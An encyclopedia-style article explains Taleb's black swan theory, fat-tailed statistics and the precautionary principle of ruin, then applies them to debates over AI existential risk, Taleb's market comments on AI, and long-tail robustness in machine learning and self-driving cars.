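# Black swan theory and the risks of artificial intelligence

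## Taleb's theory of rare events, 2001 to 2010

Black swan theory concerns why rare events with extreme effects surprise people, and how to act when nobody can calculate their probability. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist and former options trader, set it out in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), *The Black Swan* (2007, second edition 2010) and related technical papers. Taleb holds that a small number of such events explain most of what matters in history and in markets, and that models fitted to past data cannot give their probabilities. In the 2020s, people debating artificial intelligence took up the theory, some to urge caution and others to argue that nobody can forecast the technology.

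The name "black swan" comes from an old European figure of speech. The Roman poet Juvenal used a black swan as an image of something impossibly rare, and Europeans had seen only white swans until a Dutch expedition found black ones in Western Australia in 1697. A single black swan was enough to disprove the rule that all swans are white, however many white ones people had seen over the centuries.

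### From options trading to the books

An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something later at a price agreed today. Whoever sells options collects a small fee each time and usually keeps it, but a large enough price move can make one contract cost more than years of fees brought in. Taleb spent about twenty years managing portfolios of options. He was working for the bank First Boston when stock markets crashed in October 1987, and a position he held reportedly made him financially independent. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) gives another case, a portfolio exposed to British interest rates. Close to 99% of its variation between 1988 and 2008 came on a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed.

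*Fooled by Randomness* applied the lesson to trading. One of its characters thinks a market will probably rise by the end of the month but bets on a fall. This bet makes sense if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%, because the average outcome is then a loss of 1.2%. *The Black Swan* extended the argument beyond finance to the First World War, the end of the Soviet Union, the personal computer and the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also explained why inventions are hard to predict, in a passage about a Stone Age forecaster and the wheel.

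### What counts as a black swan

Taleb defines a black swan by three conditions. It lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to it. Its effect is extreme, whether good or bad. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. This hindsight is also harmful, because people who find the event obvious afterwards remain as confident as before in the methods that failed to predict it.

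Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey that a butcher feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about the turkey's welfare. The evidence is therefore strongest on the evening before the butcher kills the turkey on day 1,001. The killing is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who planned the date.

Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on what the observer knows. September 11 was a black swan for the victims but not for the hijackers. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) says the banking collapse that began in 2007 was not a black swan for anyone who had looked closely at how banks measured risk. He later refused the label for the COVID-19 pandemic, because a pandemic was bound to come sooner or later. A drawback of this definition is that no list of black swans holds for all observers,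 and showing that someone foresaw a disaster does not show that others did.

A grey swan is a rare, extreme event that people know is possible. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, uses the fall of the pound after the Brexit referendum as an example. The result was unexpected, but the size of the fall was reasonably consistent with the currency's past behaviour under the right probability distribution. The same fall was a black swan to an analyst who used the wrong distribution. Unknown unknowns are hazards that nobody has thought to list, and so nobody has estimated their probability, whereas a black swan need only be missing from the list of the person it hits. A common example of an unknown unknown is the metal fatigue that brought down Comet airliners in the 1950s.

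A tail risk is a low-probability risk that can have very large consequences. The name refers to the "tails", or thin outer ends, of a probability curve. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Taleb points out that existential risks are necessarily absent from past data, since no one would be left to record human extinction.

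### Mediocristan and Extremistan

How much a surprise can matter depends on the quantity involved. Taleb sorts quantities into two imaginary countries, Mediocristan, where no single case significantly changes the total, and Extremistan, where one case can dominate it. Weight belongs to Mediocristan. If a person weighing 600 kilograms joins a thousand people who weigh 70 kilograms each, the group's total weight rises by less than 1%. Wealth belongs to Extremistan. If the same thousand people own $100,000 each, a newcomer with $50 billion multiplies their total wealth by about 500.

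An extreme total requires several unusual cases together in Mediocristan, but only one in Extremistan. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most likely explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If two people picked at random have $36 million between them, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Mathematically, this depends on how quickly probability falls with distance from the average. The normal distribution, or bell curve, describes Mediocristan. Distance along it is measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The chance of a value more than 2 standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 44. For more than 4 standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 31,600, some 720 times smaller. For more than 8, it is smaller again by a factor of about 51 billion.

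Quantities in Extremistan typically follow a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. The lower α, the tail exponent, is, the fatter the tail. Doubling x divides the probability by 2 to the power α, however large x already is. In Taleb's example of wealth, α is 2, so each doubling divides the probability by 4. In that example, 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 more than $4 million, 1 in 4,000 more than $8 million and 1 in 16,000 more than $16 million. From here on, "fat tails" means that extreme values are common enough for one of them to dominate the total.

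Taleb explains that fatter tails make rare events far larger, not more frequent as people often assume, and place more values near the average. In a normal distribution, 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average. As the tails fatten to resemble those of financial markets, the share rises to between 75% and 95%. This is one reason why a record without extreme events is poor evidence of safety.

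Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, failed in 1998. At least two partners called the market move responsible a ten-standard-deviation event. Such an event has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a power law of the same scale with an exponent of 2. Taleb puts both figures into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution beforehand should afterwards give it a probability of about 2 in 10^15. On this reasoning, the partners blamed bad luck when their model was wrong. The calculation simplifies by allowing only two distributions, but the gap between them is so wide that adding a third would hardly make the normal distribution more plausible.

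### Why past data understate the risk

Much of statistics rests on the law of large numbers, under which the average of a sample settles towards the true average as the sample grows. With fat tails it settles very slowly, if there is a true average at all. Taleb calculates how many observations different distributions need to match the precision of 30 observations from a normal distribution. A symmetric distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5 needs 567. The "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land, needs on the order of a hundred billion, which is more than any historical record contains.

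Averages taken from short records also tend to be too low, because rare large values determine the average and a short record probably lacks them. In a power law of roughly the 80/20 kind, 92% of observations lie below the true average. When the large values are losses, the record therefore tends to make the average loss look smaller than it is. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo tried to correct for this in the death tolls of wars by first estimating the shape of the tail and then deriving the average from it. Their averages were 3.3 to 3.8 times those in the recorded data, depending on the minimum size of war they included.

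Engineers who build a levee to withstand the worst flood on record are treating a worse one as impossible, even though that flood was worse than any before it when it came.

The rarer an event is, the more data it takes to estimate its frequency. An event that occurs about once in 1,000 days requires perhaps 3,000 days of data, and one that occurs once in 5,000 days requires 15,000 or more. If rarer events are also more damaging, the most damaging events are the ones whose frequency is least well known. Survivorship also biases the data, because banks and funds that suffered a catastrophe have usually dropped out of the record.

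These mathematical arguments would matter little if extreme values were as rare in real data as a normal distribution predicts. Taleb checked 43 economic variables, including stock indices, currencies, metals and crops, most with decades of daily prices. He measured how much of each variable's kurtosis, a statistic that gives large movements very heavy weight, came from its largest daily move. For a normal distribution, the share should be about 0.6%. It was 79% for the American S&P 500 stock index over 56 years and 94% for silver over 46 years, so any risk estimate based on kurtosis in these markets depends mostly on one day. The share for wheat was only 2%. The problem is therefore much worse in some markets than in others, although Taleb found fat tails in all of them.

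### The fourth quadrant

Fat tails are dangerous only for some decisions. Some decisions depend only on whether an event happens. A bet on an election, for example, pays the same for a narrow win as for a landslide. Others, such as decisions about investments, insurance or epidemics, depend on how large the event is. In Taleb's notation, each possible outcome x has a probability p(x) and a payoff weight f(x), and the decision depends on the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all outcomes. For a yes-or-no bet, f(x) is 1, so only the probability matters. For an ordinary investment, f(x) is x. For some financial contracts it grows like x², which gives the most weight to the tail, the least known part of the distribution.

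Crossing the two distinctions gives a map with four fields, which Taleb published in 2008 to mark where statistics can be trusted.

| | Thin tails (Mediocristan) | Fat tails (Extremistan) |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff depends only on whether the event happens** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: known difficulties, limited harm |
| **Payoff depends on the size of the event** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: statistical estimates are unsafe as a basis for decisions |

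In his map, Taleb places a quantity in Extremistan when its probabilities are unknown, as well as when there is evidence of fat tails. He argues that a careful person wants evidence that water is safe before drinking it, and doesn't need proof that it is poisoned to refuse. The rule is sensible when little is lost by refusing. It is less helpful when abstaining also has serious drawbacks, a difficulty Taleb faced again in 2014, when he and several coauthors developed the idea into a precautionary principle for risks of ruin.

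Taleb advises people in the fourth quadrant to change their exposure rather than try to improve their forecasts. He illustrates this with a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's market movement in standard deviations. In one week, the market moves by 1 on five days and by 0 on two, and the contract earns 2. In another, it does not move for six days and then moves by 5 on the seventh, and the contract loses 18. The average daily movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so a trader could have forecast it perfectly and still gone bankrupt. A clause capping each day's loss at 3 would have turned the second week's loss into a gain of 3, before the price of the clause, without requiring any forecast of the seventh day.

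Taleb calls this "clipping tails". For a private investor, *The Black Swan* recommends a "barbell", with 85 to 90% of the money in the safest assets available and the rest in very speculative bets. This caps the possible loss at a known amount without capping the gain. Black swans can be good, and the speculative bets are meant to profit from those.

Taleb's advice to cap losses works best for a single party that can trade with another. A cap on one side of a contract can leave the loss with the other side, and Taleb warns insurers never to write an uncapped policy where catastrophe is possible. When a risk falls on everyone, there is no outside party to take on the loss, and the only way to limit the risk is to do less of whatever causes it.

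### Statisticians and dragon-kings

Many statisticians answered that their field had long dealt with extremes. The American Statistical Association held a panel on black swans at its annual meeting in Denver in August 2008. By Taleb's account, the speakers distinguished statisticians, who design the tools, from people in other fields who learn them from textbooks, and blamed the failures on these users' poor training. Taleb largely accepted this and called professional statisticians remarkably self-critical. He added that the untrained users included the regulators and risk managers in charge of the banking system.

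Taleb had less patience with the remark that there was "nothing new about fat tails". He says he heard it repeatedly from professors and practitioners who had just presented an analysis based on variance or on value at risk, a standard bank estimate of how much a portfolio might lose. In his view, anyone who accepts that a quantity has fat tails must give up most of the usual tools. He criticizes robust statistics just as strongly. These methods are designed to change little when an outlier appears, but he argues that under fat tails the outlier holds most of the information.

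The statisticians have a good case on the mathematics. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, predates Taleb's books, and he exempts it from his criticism and uses it throughout his technical work. The method he and Cirillo applied to wars is also statistical. But the objection does not refute his claim that, in practice, institutions with a great deal at stake were using the wrong tools, and the events of 2008 support that claim. Nor does the objection apply to cases in which there are no data to fit a tail to.

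Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich who studies financial crises, criticises the theory from the opposite direction in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). He argues that some of the largest events, which he calls dragon-kings, are more extreme than even a power law would suggest and arise by mechanisms of their own. One example is Paris. The sizes of other French cities closely follow a power law, but Paris, after centuries of centralised government, is several times larger than that law implies. Another example is the final break of a material under stress, which releases far more energy than any of the small cracks before it.

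Sornette's financial example shows the mistake of treating daily losses as independent. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq share index happens about once in four years, or once in 1,000 trading days. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and occur about once in four million years. But crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades. Sornette concludes that losses during a crash lead to further losses as investors react to one another, so anyone who studies single days will miss the crash as a whole.

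If a mechanism of this kind builds up over time, it may give warning. Under a pure power law, a great earthquake is a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes it beforehand. Sornette argues that a dragon-king comes as a system nears a tipping point, and that the approach leaves traces, such as prices that grow at an accelerating rate. *Prediction* (2010) presents the idea as a "frontal refutal" of black swans. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette calls black swans in finance a myth and says his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These warnings count in his favour, but a warning system also has to be judged by its false alarms and misses.

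Taleb found that across his 43 variables, large movements in one year did not predict large movements in the next, although ordinary variation did predict ordinary variation. This is evidence against forecasting extremes from earlier extremes, but not against Sornette's method, which uses patterns in the path of prices before a crash.

Sornette and Taleb also use "black swan" differently. Sornette applies it to a very large draw from a known power law, which Taleb calls a grey swan. A crash that Sornette's group saw coming could still be a black swan to the banks that did not. The two men disagree mainly over what to do. Sornette would monitor the system for signs of instability, while Taleb would arrange matters so that missing the signs is survivable. An investor can do both, but monitoring depends on having seen enough earlier crises, or understanding the mechanism well enough, to know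 which signs to look for, and neither may be possible before the first event of its kind.

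## The argument from ruin, and what Taleb says about AI, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Taleb worked with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam to turn his advice on risks that fall on everyone into a formal rule. Their rule, the precautionary principle of ruin, is that nobody should take an action suspected of risking systemic, irreversible harm unless it is nearly certain to be safe. Whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof. Their paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applies the rule to genetically modified crops and nuclear power but does not mention AI.

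Governments had already adopted a milder rule. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Unlike the Rio rule, the 2014 rule leaves no room to weigh costs, but it covers far fewer actions.

### Harm and ruin

Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot place another bet. The extinction of a species is another example. Mathematicians call the point of ruin an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it stops there.

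For harm short of ruin, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies possible gains and losses by their probabilities and compares the results. They argue that this method fails for ruin because the damage is permanent. They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They consider destroying everything far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also takes away the future.

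### Small risks, taken repeatedly

A second argument, which does not depend on infinite harm, is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If an action carries a probability p of ruin and the risks are independent, the probability of surviving it n times is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Someone who accepts such a risk as a one-off will usually have an equally good reason to accept it next time.

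In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb gave the podcaster Joseph Walker a more everyday example. The pleasure of a single cigarette may well outweigh its risk, but hardly anyone smokes only one, so the risk should be judged for the whole habit. He also defended people who refuse a bet with a 55% chance of winning, because someone who keeps taking such bets with large stakes can go broke before the favourable odds pay off.

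The 2014 paper treats eventual ruin as certain for anyone who keeps taking such risks, but this is true only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and the risk halves each time, the risks add up to 2%, and the probability of ruin over an endless series is just under 2%. If the risks are instead 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, their sum grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain, although its probability is still only about 13% after a million exposures. A society that learns quickly enough from each exposure can therefore keep taking risks indefinitely without making ruin certain. Because nobody can learn from ruin itself, the society has to learn from theory or near misses.

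### Why doubt calls for caution

Taleb and his coauthors argue that doubts about a scientific model should make people more careful, although people often cite such doubts as a reason to ignore the model's warnings. Suppose ruin lies 4 standard deviations below the outcome a model predicts. Under a normal distribution, the probability of ruin is about 1 in 31,600. If doubts about the model double the standard deviation, the same point is only 2 standard deviations away, and the probability rises to about 1 in 44. Very good outcomes also become more likely, but they cannot compensate for ruin. On this reasoning, someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policy.

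Extra uncertainty matters most when tails are fat. Taleb and colleagues note that with thin tails and a distant threshold, it might raise the probability of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is still negligible. With fat tails, the probability is substantial to begin with.

The argument assumes that doubt about a model widens the range of outcomes without moving the average, and that the model predicts survival. If the model predicts ruin, doubting it raises the estimated chance of survival. So doubt should worry a developer who puts the risk from a new technology at one in a million, but reassure someone who puts it at 99%.

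### Why crops but not reactors

The coauthors adapt Taleb's 2008 map of four quadrants to show where the rule applies. They keep its distinction between thin and fat tails but replace the type of payoff with the reach of the harm.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

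Small-scale nuclear power falls outside the last field. A meltdown can do great damage, but researchers have studied radiation and reactor accidents extensively, and the damage from one plant is far from global, so cost-benefit analysis makes sense. The coauthors would apply the principle if nuclear power grew so large that its harm was no longer local, but they do not say how large that is. Taleb discloses in the paper that a nuclear industry association paid him to lecture in 2011.

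Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in the last category because the crops spread. They can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. By 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified, and corn goes into many processed foods, so a hidden health effect would reach almost everyone. Taleb and colleagues reject the comparison with traditional breeding. A breeder's mistake starts in one place and tends to die out there over generations of selection. Engineers, however, can move a gene from a fish to a tomato in one step, and farmers can then plant the result over large areas.

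This shows that a hidden defect in such crops could spread widely, but not that it could cause ruin. A harmful protein in corn might cause a worldwide health disaster from which people could still recover. The coauthors reply that nobody can foresee every effect in a complex system, and that the question is only whether global harm is possible. They also dismiss the objection that they are not biologists, arguing that nobody asks a probability theorist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. The comparison is poor because everyone knows the rules of roulette, while it takes a biologist to say how a gene might spread and what it could do.

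### Does infinite harm forbid everything?

Taken literally, the argument from ruin rules out every action, because it treats ruin as infinite harm. Any action has some conceivable chance, perhaps 1 in 10^30, of starting a chain of events that ends humanity, and that chance multiplied by infinity is still infinity. Treating the harm as infinite also makes it impossible to rank dangerous options, because a 1% risk of extinction has the same expected harm as a 50% risk.

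Taleb and colleagues discuss two versions of this objection. The first is that crossing the road is risky, so anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to stay at home. They answer that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not cause the deaths of others. The second is that the rule would stop progress. They answer that most progress has come from tinkering, where mistakes are small and people learn from them.

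The other version relies on the butterfly effect, the idea that a butterfly's wings might set off a distant hurricane. By the same reasoning, scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. The coauthors answer that in a system with as many parts as the Earth, most small disturbances die out and the rest grow only under particular conditions. They add that life has survived trillions of small natural variations a day for three billion years, so the risk from any one is practically zero.

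That reply is sensible, but it drops the claim that any probability above zero is too much and in practice introduces a threshold, which the paper does not specify. The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because of the bias Taleb himself points out in data about existential risks.

A simple repair is to treat extinction as extremely bad rather than infinitely bad. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and considerably more if future generations count. Even very small risks still need very large benefits to justify them, but people can now compare one risk with another. However, the rule is no longer absolute, and someone has to estimate the probabilities.

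### When refusing is also dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, objects that refusing to act carries risks too. With modified crops, the obvious risk is famine. Taleb and colleagues call this argument deceitful and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad policy and say the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people.

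Their answer is reasonable if hunger has other remedies and a famine, however terrible, leaves survivors who can rebuild. It does not help when refusing a technology could itself lead to ruin. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach makes this argument about AI, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He argues that something is certain to cause human extinction over a long enough period, so he is more afraid of people not building AI than of them building it. This is again the argument that repeated exposure to a risk eventually leads to ruin, applied here to supervolcanoes and climate change.

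The disagreement depends on the period considered and on whether waiting would make AI safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk of ruin each year from other causes, and that building AI adds a one-time risk of 10% but then cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. Over 50 years, the total risk is about 5% without AI and 10% with it. Over 500 years, it is 39% without AI and 14% with it, which supports Bach. But if people could make AI entirely safe by waiting 50 years, the risk over the 500 years would be only 9%. So even if building AI would reduce the long-run risk, building it later might reduce it more.

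Taleb and his coauthors are also wary of preventive measures that add something new to a system, because these can create new systemic risks. They compare overreaction to dangerous surgery on a benign growth. They prefer to remove the source of the threat or put up barriers that keep failures local. Applied to AI, this advice would favour keeping AI systems out of critical infrastructure over building a powerful AI to police the others.

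### Applying the argument to AI

By the criteria of the 2014 paper, a program that inspects parts in one factory can do only local harm, but the most widely used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, pose a systemic risk. Each of these models serves a great many people with identical copies, so every copy has the same flaws. The paper illustrates this danger with the potato famine of the 19th century, when disease spread through fields of nearly identical plants.

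It is much less clear whether the harm could be irreversible. People can usually recover from a chatbot's wrong answer or a faulty piece of code. Ruin would require something like extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and researchers disagree about whether AI could cause either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, therefore places AI among activities where scientists disagree about whether a threat exists at all, and concludes that such a threat could in theory require precautionary regulation. The 2014 rule also requires only a suspected risk. But the coauthors limit it to "genuine" risks of ruin without explaining how to tell these from imagined ones, which is most of what the two sides of the AI debate disagree about.

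The paper also favours technologies that grow by small, tested changes, such as Wikipedia and phone apps, over those that engineers design from the top down. AI only partly develops this way. Companies release products in stages and correct the faults that users find, but a new generation of models can have abilities that the previous one lacked. Testing in use also helps only if people survive the first serious failure.

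Finally, the coauthors want a long record before they accept a lack of harm as evidence of safety. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, and no record exists for systems more capable than today's. If there is any credible way such systems could lead to ruin, the 2014 rule would forbid building them until their developers could show that they were almost certainly safe. The rule would leave most narrow uses of AI to ordinary regulation.

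The blogger Scott Alexander applied a similar argument to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet, and it never recommends staking everything when there is a chance of losing. Taleb also cites it to explain why a rational person can refuse a favourable bet. Alexander imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of turning out badly. Some people die in accidents, and everyone else enjoys the successes. With ten technologies like AI and the same odds, one failure kills everyone, so the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. The even odds are only an illustration, and if the risks were far smaller, it would take many more than ten attempts to reach the same danger.

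Others support precaution without putting ruin at the centre. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) calls for applying the precautionary principle to AI without letting extreme risks dominate the debate. One of its reasons is that people have more control over the future of AI than over pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. That control would make it easier to refuse the risk than it is with most threats, if competing companies and governments could agree to do so.

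Opponents emphasise the progress that precaution would prevent. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin titled a 2019 article *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the law professor John McGinnis has written of the "folly" of regulating against an existential threat from AI. Lost progress matters only if extinction counts as a finite harm rather than an infinite one, and the argument then depends on how likely extinction is.

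### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb's remarks about AI mostly concern how well chatbots work and who will make money from them. In February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, he dismissed it as "verbalism", his word for talk built on terms without a fixed meaning. A year later he posted a "verdict", reproduced by Benzinga, that ChatGPT was "ONLY useable if you know the subject very, very well", because it made embarrassing mistakes that only a connoisseur would notice. For instance, it had explained "bar", the Aramaic word for "son", as a shift in Yiddish pronunciation. He asked why someone who already knew the subject would need ChatGPT. One answer is that checking a draft is often quicker than writing one. Taleb himself said he used the chatbot for letters of condolence.

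Both judgements concern models that are nearly three years old or older, and Taleb does not appear to have revised them publicly. His later comments do treat AI as an economic force. At a conference in Milan in 2025 he spoke of AI disrupting white-collar professions, and in 2026 he said it was reducing traffic to Wikipedia, even for settled topics in mathematics.

Taleb has given much the same warning about AI shares since 2024. investingLive's *Taleb spoke with Bloomberg TV ICYMI* summarises an October 2024 interview in which he called markets more vulnerable than at any time in the past 20 to 30 years. He compared the leading AI companies to AltaVista, a search engine that Google later displaced. On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Basak (2025) reported that Taleb saw the fall as a hint of what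 was coming. A few days later, Fortune (2025) quoted him on how much recent wealth had come from a handful of companies, especially Nvidia.

In February 2026 he extended the warning to software. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg that investors were overestimating how long the AI leaders would last and should prepare for volatility and possible bankruptcies among software companies. Oninvest adds that he was speaking at an event in Miami, where he repeated that pioneers rarely keep their lead.

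He returned to the subject of pioneers in October 2026, in an interview at the Greenwich Economic Forum. InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026) reports that he called it naive to buy AI shares simply because AI will change the world. Apple helped to create the market for personal computers and later came close to bankruptcy, and most of the companies behind the first web browsers failed. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布* (2026), reports that he also called the risk of a crash unprecedented and suggested looking beyond the developers of AI models to infrastructure and applications that benefit from AI. That advice is a little hard to reconcile with his February warning, since many application makers are software companies.

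Taleb has a professional interest in these warnings. He is distinguished scientific adviser to Universa Investments, a fund run by his former colleague Mark Spitznagel that sells protection against market crashes. The journalist Scott Patterson explains in Ferriss's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson* that Universa buys put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a set price. It chooses prices so far below the current one that the options pay out only if the market falls severely. They can lose money for years and then make very large gains. Universa's positions returned more than 4,000% in three months in early 2020.

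Patterson says that Spitznagel has forecast a huge market fall for decades and admits that he cannot predict when it will come. Taleb's warnings are similar. American shares were setting new records in October 2026, two years after he called the market exceptionally fragile. He was describing how badly the market could fall, not when, so the records do not refute him, but it is hard to say what would refute a warning without a date. The advice to hedge is easier to assess, because an investor can compare the price of protection with the loss it would cover.

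Taleb does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction. His other statements do not settle the question. Someone can accept the argument from ruin but doubt that it applies to AI, or think little of ChatGPT but still fear later systems.

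## Rare events as a problem for machine learning research, 2021 to 2026

Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so they have the weakness Taleb sees in all models fitted to past data. In 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues, from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, described this weakness as a research problem in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They used Taleb's term and called the problem "black swan and tail risk robustness". It is also called long-tail robustness, which means a system's ability to keep working in rare situations unlike its training data.

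### Stop signs and the Flash Crash

Their everyday example is the stop sign. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should ignore one, for instance on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and a mistake in any one can kill someone. The trouble comes from the cases nobody has thought of yet, since a case is no longer a black swan to an engineer who has thought of it.

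The other example is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual prices, and their trades moved prices further. Shares lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes but recovered most of it the same day. The damage came from programs reacting to one another, much as investors do in Sornette's account of crashes.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed stress tests for how machine learning systems handle rare events. Researchers would collect extreme cases, including some that people find hard, and simulate cases too rare to collect. They would also build artificial environments in which random shocks permanently change what happens next, or in which a system's outputs feed back into its inputs, as in the 2010 flash crash. Matching human performance would not be enough, since people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

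Designers can only simulate shocks that someone can imagine. Researchers hope that a system trained on many strange situations will also cope better with one that nobody imagined. They can partly check this by training a system on some kinds of shock and testing it on others.

### How safe self-driving cars have become

In 2021, cars trained on huge amounts of data still failed in rare road situations. Their overall record has since become very good. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). An analysis of 25.3 million of Waymo's miles found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among drivers in general. Compared with recent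 cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

These averages are a poor measure of safety in rare situations, which contribute few crashes to the total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles in which the type of crash that fell the most was collisions between vehicles at intersections, a familiar danger. Waymo's cars also run much the same software, so a situation that one car can't handle could cause many to fail at once. An average over past miles doesn't account for such a failure if it hasn't happened yet.

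*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator for finding unsafe events that nobody listed in advance. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the true positions of everything around the car, so errors in detecting them did not cause the crashes. The result does not apply to Waymo's software, and it depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

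### Risk as a product, and reliability in nines

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies ideas from industrial safety to the risks of AI, including existential risks. It expresses risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by moving away from populated areas, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The paper then matches four areas of AI safety research to the three factors.

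| Research area | What it tries to do | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks, unusual situations and black swans | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Spot misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour | Exposure |
| Alignment | Make the AI system itself less dangerous | Hazard |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers around the system, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by leaders | All three |

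A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would then be infinite. The argument from ruin has the same difficulty with infinite harm.

Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid the difficulty by measuring reliability in nines, a scale they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. If the probability of success is p, the number of nines is k = −log10(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four.

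If the risk of an existential catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, yearly reliability is 99%, or two nines, and humanity would survive for about 100 years on average. Cutting the risk to 0.1% adds a nine and raises the average to about 1,000 years. Another nine raises it to about 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that adding nines is very valuable even when a system is already reliable.

This depends on how much one values the distant future. The first improvement raises the chance of surviving the next century from 37% to 90%, and the second raises it from 90% to 99%. Someone who cares mainly about the next hundred years therefore gains much less from the second, although it adds ten times as many expected years.

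### What a clean record can prove

A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing 99.99% reliability with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, and each additional nine takes ten times as many. By the same calculation, showing that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one.

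Even self-driving cars have barely driven far enough to show whether they reduce traffic deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company would need roughly 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars do better. Waymo's total mileage in February 2026 would have fallen just short of that even if its cars had had no fatal crashes. Crashes with injuries are far more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger.

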